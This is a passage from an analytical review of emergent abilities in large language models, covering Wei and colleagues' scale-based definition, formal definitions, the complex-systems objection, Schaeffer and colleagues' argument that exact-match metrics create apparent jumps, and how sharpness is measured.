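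Even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason, and proposed training a model of a different design. But Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

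Wei and colleagues also count a technique as emergent if it doesn't improve performance, or lowers it, until models are large enough. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The table gives some of the onsets they list.

| Ability | Models | Training compute at onset | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition, after training to write out the working | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
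| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 1.3 × 10²² | 7.1 billion |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Maths word problems with chain of thought | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

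The onset of an ability, meaning the model size at which it appears, depends on the score we require to call it present. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1, 8 and 80 percent of three-digit additions right, respectively. If 8 percent is enough, the onset is at 13 billion. If we require half the sums to be right, it is somewhere between 13 and 175 billion, and we can't locate it more precisely from these three results.

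### Why the onset is not a fixed property of an ability

Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed. On 14 tasks from the BIG-Bench test collection, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance, but PaLM did better than chance with only 62 billion parameters and less training compute. Better training data may be one reason. In another case, one team found that training on written instructions helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more, but a second team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

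The PaLM result also shows that "smaller models" has to mean smaller models of the same family. If the comparison included every language model, those 14 abilities would be present in a smaller model but absent from two larger ones.

Wei and colleagues suggest treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables, and plot MMLU scores against how well each model predicts a fixed body of text. Building on this idea, Du and colleagues later defined an ability as emergent if models with a higher training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

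Whether an ability appears can also depend on the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, Sheng Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks and found that, without solved examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning (the use of examples in the prompt) together with memory and knowledge of language. Havlík (2025) replies in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that inputs are integral to how a network works, and that nothing at the level of individual neurons marks some inputs as examples and others as the question. Lu's result suggests that many of the listed abilities are one ability, learning from examples, applied to different tasks. It doesn't show that the abilities were absent, because Wei and colleagues had already defined them as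 the ability to do a task through few-shot prompting.

### Attempts at an exact definition

Zhilin Zhao's monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* makes these choices part of the definition. Zhao defines an "ability observable" as an average score:

$$A_s(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_\lambda}\bigl[m(M_s, x, y)\bigr]$$

Here $M_s$ is the model at scale $s$, though $s$ can also be training time or another variable. $\mathcal{D}_\lambda$ is the distribution of questions $x$ and correct answers $y$ under a task condition $\lambda$, and $m$ is the metric. Changing the sequence of models, the questions or the metric gives a different observable, which may behave differently.

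Zhao calls an observable an "emergence candidate" if each finite model gives a smooth curve but the curves approach a limit that changes sharply near some critical value of $\lambda$. For example, tanh(Nx) is smooth for any finite N but steepens towards a step as N grows. Zhao's sharp change occurs as the task condition $\lambda$ varies, whereas Wei and colleagues looked for one as the scale $s$ varies.

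A simple model shows how little a candidate may involve. Suppose that a fraction $\lambda$ of all documents contain a worked solution to a given task, and that a language model can do the task once it has trained on at least one of them. After $s$ documents, the expected share of such tasks that it can do is

$$A_s(\lambda) = 1 - (1 - \lambda)^s$$

For every $s$ this is smooth in $\lambda$, but the limit is 0 at $\lambda = 0$ and 1 at every positive $\lambda$, so it is a candidate for emergence. If one document in a million contains a solution, the model can do 1 percent of the tasks after 10,000 documents, 10 percent after 100,000, 63 percent after a million and nearly all after 10 million. Plotted against scale in powers of ten, this looks much like the arithmetic results. But the model learns every task in the same way, and we can predict the whole curve with one line of algebra.

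Zhao accepts that a candidate doesn't prove that a new mechanism has formed, and defines "mechanistic emergence" separately. It requires an internal mechanism $H_s$ that determines the score, up to an error that vanishes with scale. As scale increases, $H_s$ must also approach a limit qualitatively different from the mechanism in small models. One example is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Researchers can test whether such a mechanism is responsible for an ability by disabling it to see if the ability disappears, then restoring it to see if the ability returns. The definition has no criterion for when two mechanisms are qualitatively different, which is the same gap that Rueger tried to fill in Wimsatt's conditions.

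Zhao also gives a condition that guarantees a finite model has an ability. Suppose an ideal model with unlimited data, size and training would score 0.9 on some kind of question, and we count the ability as present at 0.6. A real model has the ability if its errors from limited data, size and training add up to less than the margin of 0.3. The guarantee therefore begins to apply when the total falls from 0.31 to 0.29, although the model has hardly changed.

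In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) write a model's performance as $\mathcal{E}(N, P, K)$, where $N$ is the amount of training data, $P$ the number of parameters and $K$ the number of training steps. Their only criterion for emergent intelligence is that this quantity has a limit as all three go to infinity. They compare this to the way a sequence of fractions can converge to an irrational number.

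That comparison shows a weakness in the definition. The fractions 3, 3.1, 3.14 and so on approach π, which is not a fraction, so the limit has a property that no member of the sequence has. But 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on approach 1, which is a fraction like the rest. The definition requires only that a limit exists, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases. A program that gives the same answer to every question at every scale has constant performance, which has a limit, so the program would have emergent intelligence under the definition. Shu and colleagues also assume at one point that a model's excess risk (how far its expected loss exceeds the best possible) never rises as data, size or training increase. A quantity that never rises and can't fall below zero always has a limit, so this assumption alone would make every model qualify.

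Their theorems are more informative about a different matter, which is whether a network still makes sense with infinitely many layers. Let $L(T)$ be the largest factor by which a layer $T$ can stretch the distance between two inputs. Shu and colleagues use the average stretch per application when the layer is applied over and over:

$$\text{Lip}(T) = \lim_{n \to \infty} L(T^n)^{1/n}$$

Under some further conditions, the infinite network exists exactly when this number is at most 1 for all sufficiently late layers and the layers converge quickly enough to a common form. Networks built like GPT-2 meet this criterion, given an additional assumption about their layers, but networks built like GPT-1 don't, because they normalise the signal at a different point. In experiments with 6 to 96 layers, training became unstable with the GPT-1 design but not with the GPT-2 design. This is decent evidence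 about which designs train well, but it doesn't show that a large GPT-2 can do anything a small one can't.

Shu and colleagues say that their results, unlike others, don't depend on the choice of distance. This is true if neither of the two distances being compared is ever more than a fixed multiple of the other. Suppose that multiple is 100. Since $L(T^n)$ is a ratio of distances, its two values can then differ by a factor of at most 100 × 100, or 10,000. The $n$th root of 10,000 is 2.51 for $n = 10$ but only 1.009 for $n = 1000$, so the difference vanishes as $n$ grows. The argument doesn't cover the logarithmic distance that changed the verdict on Berger's measure, because no fixed multiple relates that distance to the ordinary one.

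### The objection from complex-systems science

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that a jump in a score is not emergence in the sense used in complex systems research. They say a system has emergent properties when it reorganises so that a new, shorter description can predict its behaviour without the microscopic details. Fluid dynamics, which Crowther also uses as an example, is such a description. This definition does not require the change to be abrupt.

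They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

1. Adding more components of the same kind produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
2. The system goes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition, to an organisation that needs a new description.
3. The system compresses information internally and uses the compressed form to work better.
4. It finds a small set of building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, with which it encodes regularities.
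5. It can use what it acquired on one task to solve different ones.

A sharp rise in accuracy resembles the second condition, but Krakauer and colleagues point out that the condition concerns the system's organisation, which a score doesn't reveal. They add that temperature, which controls whether water freezes, is a single number, whereas "scale" covers billions of interdependent parameters and a vast body of human writing.

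Whether an ability counts as emergent also depends on where its structure comes from. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts following simple rules produce something complex. Quartz generates a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes its structure from a complex environment, as brains, economies and language models do. Such a system can still have emergent properties. For example, evolution shaped each bird in a flock, but a few rules about spacing and direction describe how the whole flock moves. In a language model, however, training has adjusted every parameter individually, so an impressive ability may just be what the training put in.

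Their best example is an unfinished computer program that does nothing useful until a programmer adds the final loop. Its performance then jumps from zero to perfect, but nobody would call the result emergent. So a jump isn't sufficient for emergence in their sense, and the fluid example shows that it isn't necessary either.

Krakauer and colleagues do find partial evidence in OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. That would be the kind of compressed model Krakauer and colleagues want, though it involved no increase in scale. They consider the case uncertain because a later study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network used it to choose legal moves was weak.

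### Replies

Berti and colleagues largely accept the objection in their survey. They consider an ability most convincingly emergent when a compressed internal mechanism explains it. To check this, they ask whether a simple circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether one can predict the behaviour from the circuit without looking at individual weights. Researchers have begun to gather such evidence for a handful of abilities. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested this way, so we don't know whether they are emergent in Krakauer's sense.

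The two sides may also be using one word for two things. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University, separates the complex-systems sense of emergence from the "related—but distinct" sense common for language models. It holds that deep learning inherently involves emergence in the complex-systems sense, since a network's internal properties are hard to predict from its individual parameters. Krakauer and colleagues would require more than unpredictability, because a system can be hard to predict without having a shorter description. Separating the two senses settles the dispute over the word but leaves open the empirical question of how often a sharp rise in a score comes with a reorganisation inside the model.

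Havlík agrees that the definition by scale is too superficial because it ignores internal mechanisms, but he maintains that the abilities are genuinely emergent. He argues that they arise from the cooperation of many simple neurons, none of which has them. By itself, this argument would also make the 9 kg total of three objects emergent, so he also needs to argue that networks are nonlinear and extremely sensitive to small changes. He cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter the trained network as much as choosing all new starting weights.

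He also imagines that developers had built only large models. Nobody could then have defined emergent abilities by comparison with small models, yet the abilities would still have arisen. This thought experiment shows that comparing models doesn't explain where an ability comes from. But it doesn't refute the definition by scale, because whether smaller models would lack an ability doesn't depend on whether anyone has built them.

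### Applying the philosophers' criteria

The following comparison is inferred from the two literatures, and neither reports it. Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability by comparing a large model with smaller models of the same family. The smaller models are neither parts of the large model nor its earlier states, so the novelty is not quite synchronic or diachronic. It is closest to the novelty Rueger describes, where a system is compared with a reference system that differs only in a control parameter. Here that parameter is scale. The match is rough because developers who enlarge a model often also change the amount of training text.

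The metric helps determine which models count as similar. Suppose the correct answer to a sum is 722, and one model answers 723 while another answers 100. Both score 0 under exact match, so they count as similar to each other and different from a model that answers 722. A metric that gives credit for each correct digit puts the first model much closer to success. Schaeffer and colleagues based their case against sharp gains on this kind of difference. As with Fletcher's similarity structures, the right choice depends on the purpose. Exact match suits someone who needs correct invoices, and partial credit suits someone looking for early signs of progress. The similarity structure also depends on the questions and the prompts.

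A jump described in this way would be at most weak emergence. Strong emergence in Chalmers's sense requires that an ability could not be deduced even from complete knowledge of the model, which is a much stronger condition than being unforeseeable from smaller models. Anyone with the parameters and the prompt can work out a model's answers by arithmetic. Training is also a computation, so someone who knew the data, the program, the random choices and how the hardware rounds numbers could in principle derive the parameters too. Havlík denies that a network's generalisation can be deduced from the activity of its neurons, even in principle. But he also says that a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, so his denial is plausible only if running the network doesn't count as a deduction.

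Whether the jump is even weakly emergent depends on the definition. In Chalmers's sense, it is weakly emergent if the ability is unexpected given how the model works. Many people found it unexpected in 2022, though fewer may now. Under Bedau's definition, it is weakly emergent if the ability can be derived only by carrying out the training and testing step by step. The sensitivity that Havlík describes makes this plausible for a model's exact parameters, but an average score may be easier to derive, and a reliable forecast from small models might count as a way to skip those steps.

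Crowther requires emergent behaviour to be both novel and autonomous, which helps show where the disagreement with Krakauer and colleagues lies. A jump in a score is evidence of novelty relative to smaller models. Krakauer and colleagues' demand for a description that works without the individual weights concerns autonomy, and no plot of scores against scale can meet it.

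## The argument that the metric creates the sharp gains

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many reported jumps in scores come from the way researchers score models, not from the models themselves. In their view, models get better at predicting each token gradually, and metrics such as exact match make this gradual improvement look like a sudden leap. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. Berti and colleagues describe the resulting dispute as the central one in the field.

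Schaeffer and colleagues use "emergent ability" to mean a change that is both sharp and unpredictable, which is narrower than Wei and colleagues' definition. They don't deny that large models can do things that small ones can't.

### From a smooth loss to a jump in accuracy

The argument has four steps. (Here $L$ is the length of an answer in tokens, not the loss.)

1. The loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law as an illustration, but they don't require that particular form.
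2. The probability of getting a token right is $p = e^{-\text{loss}}$, so it rises smoothly too.
3. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of getting all $L$ tokens right is about $p^L$. This is the expected score under exact match.
4. The expected number of wrong tokens is about $L(1-p)$. This is roughly the token edit distance, which counts the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the correct answer.

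For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics behave as follows.

| Loss per token | Per-token probability p | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.3 to 0.5 corrects one more token in a five-token answer on average, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. If token errors are independent, the first increase adds 3 percentage points to exact match and the second adds 42.

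Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is often a single token. The usual metric gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two options and a larger model raises the probability of the correct one from 0.48 to 0.52. The score on that question goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score, here the squared error, falls only from 0.27 to 0.23.

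Accuracy on a whole test jumps in this way only if the model starts answering many questions correctly at about the same scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives each question a hidden score and defines accuracy as the share of questions whose score exceeds a threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, accuracy rises from 10 to 90 percent as the average score rises by about 2.6 standard deviations. The rise is therefore steeper when the questions are more similar in difficulty.

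The power law also limits how much of the sharpness answer length can explain. For an answer of $L$ tokens, exact match equals $e^{-L \times \text{loss}}$, so if loss falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of parameters, making the answer five times longer has the same effect as making the model 25 times smaller. On a logarithmic parameter axis, the five-token curve is the one-token curve moved to the right, and both need about 480 times more parameters to go from 10 to 90 percent. The five-token curve can still look more abrupt, because the smallest models tested may be on its flat bottom but partway up the one-token curve.

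The loss on the task must also fall quickly. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.97 requires the loss to fall by a factor of about 23. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text, this would take roughly 10¹⁸ times more parameters, but the GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested differ in size by a factor of 500. Part of the discrepancy is due to ordinary text never being fully predictable, whereas a sum has one right answer. Even so, the metric doesn't explain why models improve so much faster at arithmetic than at predicting text in general.

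### Too few questions and too few models

A small test can make a weak ability look like no ability at all. At a per-token accuracy of $p = 0.3$, a model gets a five-token answer exactly right 0.24 percent of the time. If the tokens are digits, that is about 240 times the rate expected from guessing, but the model will still score zero on a 100-question test about 78 percent of the time. It would take around 1,230 questions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one correct answer. Edit distance can detect the ability from the same 100 answers because it gives partial credit, and about 150 of their 500 tokens will be right.

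At $p = 0.5$, a model that can sometimes do the task has only a 4 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. When this happens, a plot can show zero for that model and a small positive score for the next, although the first could already do the task occasionally. Schaeffer and colleagues define a test's resolution as the smallest difference it can detect, and they treat low resolution as a secondary cause of apparent jumps.

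They also point to a shortage of large models. When they ran their experiments, OpenAI's public interface offered GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last two differ by a factor of 26, so a gradual rise in performance between them would appear as a single step.

### Arithmetic, rescored and retested

The first experiment used two tasks on which others had reported emergent abilities, multiplying two 2-digit numbers and adding two 4-digit numbers. Each prompt included two solved examples. Schaeffer and colleagues made three predictions:

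1. If they kept the models' outputs and replaced exact match with token edit distance, the improvement would look smooth.
2. If they kept exact match and used more questions, the small models would score above chance.
3. Longer answers would lower exact match roughly geometrically, by a constant factor per token, but would raise edit distance roughly in proportion to length.

They report that all three predictions held. On four- or five-digit answers, exact match jumped, but edit distance improved smoothly for the same outputs. With more test questions, every model scored above chance.

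The third prediction is the most informative because it tests the shape of the relationship. Almost any partial-credit metric will look smoother than exact match, but exact match does not have to fall geometrically with length.

Berti and colleagues are not persuaded. They see irregularities in the supposedly smooth curves, and they note that the claimed match with the mathematical model is only qualitative, with no error bounds or statistical tests. A much stronger test would be hard with four language models, because a smooth curve and a curve with a kink could both pass close to four points.

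They also think edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one digit wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to use edit distance to decide whether a model can add. It matters less for Schaeffer and colleagues' question of whether the models' predictions of individual tokens improve gradually.

A third objection concerns the plot of the retest, which has a logarithmic vertical axis. On such an axis, a rise from 10 to 100 percent takes up the same space as a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. Since the logarithm of $p^L$ is the loss multiplied by $-L$, plotting accuracy this way amounts to plotting the loss again. Berti and colleagues are right that the large gain in accuracy remains. But the plot does show that the small models' accuracy was low rather than zero, as the second prediction required.

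### The pattern across BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether metrics create the jumps by examining published results from BIG-Bench, the collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of Wei and colleagues' examples. If metrics create the jumps, they should be concentrated in a few metrics, whereas jumps that reflect sudden changes in the models should appear under every reasonable metric.

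They used a score from the BIG-Bench project that compares the total gain with the typical step between neighbouring models. Of the project's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. They then checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand and found only 4 of the 39 metrics there. More than 92 percent of the cases on the list used either exact match or the all-or-nothing score for multiple choice.

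The 92 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how common the two metrics are in BIG-Bench. If 90 percent of all BIG-Bench results used them, we would expect a figure close to 92 percent even if the choice of metric made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, so jumps could also have appeared under the other metrics.

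Berti and colleagues object to the cut-off, which required a case to score above 100 to count as emergent. A set of four models that got 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would score only 8.5, although many people would call the last step a jump. A lower cut-off might add cases under other metrics, but it wouldn't affect the result from Wei's annotations.

Chance may also explain some jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which gives up to 88,000 combinations. The paper's figure of about a million seems to be a slip. Someone who searches that many curves for jumps will probably find a few that are only noise.

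Rescoring individual tasks is a more direct test. The outputs of Google's LaMDA models were available, so Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's performance seemed to jump under the multiple-choice score. The jumps disappeared. This is good evidence about those tasks, but there were only three, and according to Berti and colleagues, one (on Swahili proverbs) had not shown a jump under the original metric either.

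### Making vision models jump

Nobody had reported abrupt abilities in vision models, as far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew, so they tried to produce some by changing only the metric. They used three kinds of network:

- Autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, improved smoothly when scored by their average squared error. When the score was the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, they seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.
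- Small convolutional networks learned to read handwritten digits. Their accuracy on single digits rose in the ordinary way, but the chance of reading a whole set of digits correctly rose sharply.
- Transformers, the type of network behind language models, classified handwritten characters and showed the same effect when they had to get every character in a sequence right.

The arithmetic is the same as for sums. A network that classifies 80 percent of digits correctly gets ten in a row right 11 percent of the time. That rises to 60 percent when accuracy per digit is 95 percent, and to 90 percent when it is 99 percent. Assuming that errors are independent is safer here than for sums, at least for the digits, because they were separate test images.

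These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump where the underlying improvement is gradual, but they can't show that this happened in any particular language model.

### Are errors on different tokens independent?

Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption is false but defend it as an approximation that gives qualitatively correct results. They add in an appendix that the probability of an error isn't constant from token to token.

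The difference between the two metrics depends on this assumption. Suppose a model gets half of all sums completely right and every token wrong in the other half. Its per-token probability and exact-match score are then both 0.5, whereas the assumption would predict an exact-match score of 0.03. If models improved by getting more sums completely right in this way, exact match would rise as fast as the share of correct tokens, and changing the metric would not remove a jump. The roughly geometric fall with length suggests that the GPT-3 models did not behave this way on the two arithmetic tasks.

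More recent models depart from the formula. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 eight kinds of repetitive task, such as adding long numbers and reversing lists, using about 200,000 prompts. They found that a constant, independent chance of error per token did not fit the results well. They propose instead that small errors in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each token influences the others, build up until they cross a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions in which a prediction can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it reduces to

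$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $c$ is the length of the task. Suppose this formula and the independent one both give 63 percent at length 100. At length 50, the independent formula gives 80 percent and theirs gives 98. At length 400, the figures are 16 and 6 percent. Accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then falls more steeply. The fit was very good on many tasks, though there were systematic deviations on some, and the formula failed completely in one case.

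This result counts against $p^L$ but not against the broader argument. At length 100, reducing the noise rate by a factor of 50, from 0.001 to 0.00002, raises accuracy from about 10 to 99 percent. A gradual improvement in something other than the score can still produce a steep rise in the score. (Raju and Netrapalli varied the length of the task rather than the size of the model, so they did not test this directly.)

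For longer texts, *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes the failure of the formula that treats token errors as independent to a few key tokens where most of the difficulty is concentrated. If all 100 tokens have a 1 percent chance of error, only 37 percent of outputs will be free of errors. If just 10 tokens have that chance and the rest are almost certain to be correct, about 90 percent will be. The paper also points out that models often correct themselves later in the text. This helps with a long argument but not under exact match, where a wrong token counts against the answer even if the model later corrects it.

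### Smooth averages can hide abrupt learning

The first step of the argument is that loss falls smoothly. This is well established for the average over large amounts of text, but Schaeffer and colleagues need it to hold for the particular task. A task that accounts for a millionth of the text could go from complete failure to perfection without visibly changing the average.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that networks learn discrete skills, each of which a network either has or lacks, and that they learn the most frequently used skills first. If the frequencies follow a power law, the average loss does too, even though the network learns each skill abruptly.

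In one experiment with an artificial problem, a small network received a string of bits and had to tell whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. The problem had 500 versions, each using different positions, and some versions were much more common than others. The network learned each version suddenly, but the average loss still followed a smooth power law.

The pattern was less clear in real language. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, while on most tokens it improved at several sizes. The researchers suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many skills, but the data would also fit a theory in which most learning is gradual.

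Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found stronger evidence of abrupt learning. They tracked the loss on individual tokens in context across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. The loss on a token typically stayed flat, fell over a limited stretch of training, and then levelled off again. The same token tended to fall at a similar point in runs with different random seeds, so the drops are unlikely to be just noise. Wang and colleagues could reconstruct how quickly the average loss fell by adding up these drops.

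They fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve of variable width. Such a curve can describe a slow decline as well as a sudden one, so a good fit alone doesn't show that learning is abrupt. The plateaus are more informative because they show that smooth progress on average doesn't imply smooth progress on a given task, so each task needs its own measurement.

Schaeffer and colleagues did make such a measurement for the two arithmetic tasks, since edit distance tracks the tokens of the answers. They also call the discrete-skills hypothesis very interesting. Under this hypothesis, a task that needs several skills would become possible only once a model had all of them, and the resulting jump would not be an artefact of the metric.

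### How much Schaeffer and colleagues claim

Schaeffer and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They argue that some previously reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they state explicitly in a section on limitations that they are not claiming language models cannot have such abilities. They could not query several of the models for which others had reported jumps, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla. They also discuss a rival theory in which the power law itself has breaks, and accept that some abilities might really appear abruptly while others only seem to.

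Some of their public statements went further. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a university news article, Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments used models that already existed, so they do not support such a forecast. Showing afterwards that a curve is smooth under some metric is much easier than choosing the metric in advance and predicting the curve.

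Koyejo was more cautious in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), where he attributed claims of sharp gains as much to researchers' choice of measurement as to the models' behaviour. This view fits the evidence better because it allows for both causes.

### Jumps that the metric does not fully explain

Wei and colleagues had themselves accepted in 2022 that scoring by exact match might make a series of small improvements look like a jump, but they called this "at best an incomplete explanation", for two main reasons.

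Their first reason was that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where a model chooses among options instead of producing a long answer. This rules out $p^L$ as a general explanation but not a metric effect, because the multiple-choice score also has a threshold, and the Brier score removed the jumps on the LaMDA tasks. On other tests, however, Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that tipping points remained under both the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice.

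Their second reason was that a smooth loss doesn't explain when accuracy will rise. Wei and colleagues examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump. On all six, the loss improved even among small models whose accuracy was no better than chance. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues, because the small models were improving in a way the usual metrics didn't show. But on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss also had an "elbow", a point where it began to fall faster, at about the scale where accuracy rose sharply.

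On the other three tasks, which were multiple choice, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options moved together at first and separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. This suggests that the models really did start to tell the options apart at that scale. However, one of these tasks had only 32 questions, so its accuracy has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points.

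Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference answer. Performance still jumped on all three written tasks they tested. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE can also produce sharp jumps. BLEU usually multiplies together scores for matching sequences of one to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it has no four-word sequence. This objection weakens the evidence from partial credit but doesn't explain the elbows in the loss, which involve neither metric.

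Jason Wei's 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the clearest example of an elbow. When the task was to convert text to or from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss had a large kink that he thought would have been hard to predict. Wei also answers two objections about the plots. The first is that a logarithmic scale for model size creates the jumps, but he finds that GPT-3's jump in arithmetic between 7 and 13 billion parameters is still visible on a linear scale. The second is that the curves would look smooth with enough models of intermediate sizes. He is willing to accept this, but replies that a curve that is flat up to some size and then rises is still worth explaining, since nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the flat part.

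### When only the exact answer will do

Wei also argues that exact match is often the right metric. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric may depend on what people want.

The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases gradually with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly once she can jump about a metre. Both curves are accurate, but the height is more useful to a coach tracking her training and the chance to someone betting on whether she will clear the hurdle.

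Many useful tasks are pass or fail. If a calculation has 20 steps and every one has to be right, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish correctly about 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will succeed about 82 percent of the time. This difference isn't an artifact of the metric, and it matters to anyone who relies on the result.

Exact match resembles the yes-or-no quantity that Butterfield blamed for making limits seem mysterious, although the comparison appears in neither literature. Per-token probabilities can make a jump less mysterious, but the jump still matters to people who need a fully correct answer.

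In *are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that researchers had chosen accuracy before anyone knew about the jumps, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance afterwards to remove them. Another replied that partial credit is a natural idea even for someone who has never heard of emergence, and predicted that progress on most future benchmarks would look gradual under edit distance and the Brier score. Testing that prediction is fairer than rescoring old results, because the metrics are chosen before the data exist.

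Whether we can use a smooth metric to predict when exact success will arrive may depend on the task. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are still unpredictable in one sense, because Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain which metrics will improve abruptly or when. For a five-digit sum, we know which tokens have to be right, so we could measure $p$ in small models, extrapolate it and raise it to the fifth power. Windows on Theory points out that for a task like finding a new proof, we may not know how to divide the work into predictable steps until someone has done it.

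## How sharpness is measured

Anyone who says that a metric creates or removes a jump needs a standard for what counts as one. A finite number of models can't show a literal discontinuity, so the standard has to compare the steepness of a rise with the spacing of the models. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters scores 6 percent and the next larger model tested, with 175 billion, scores 60 percent. The score could have risen evenly across that 25-fold gap or entirely between 20 and 21 billion parameters. If scores never fall with size, the 54-point rise took at most a 25-fold increase in parameters, but it could have taken an arbitrarily small one.

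### Linearity and breakthroughness

The BIG-Bench project summarised each curve with two numbers, linearity and breakthroughness. Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the scores of a family's models in order of size, and let $R$ be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. Then

$$\text{linearity} = \frac{R}{\sqrt{\text{mean of } (y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}, \qquad \text{breakthroughness} = \frac{R}{\sqrt{\text{median of } (y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

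Breakthroughness is the "emergence score" that Schaeffer and colleagues used in their analysis of BIG-Bench. A single large step raises the mean a lot but barely affects the median, so a curve with one jump has high breakthroughness and low linearity.

If five models score 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.60, the steps between consecutive scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.54. The median of the squared steps is 0.00025, and its square root is 0.0158. The scores have a range of 0.58, so breakthroughness is 0.58/0.0158, or about 37. The table compares this example with some variations.

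| Scores | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.60 | 2.1 | 37 |
| The same ends with an even rise | 4 | 4 |
| The first row without its second model | 1.9 | 19 |
| 0.020, 0.021, 0.022, 0.021, 0.600 | 2.0 | 580 |
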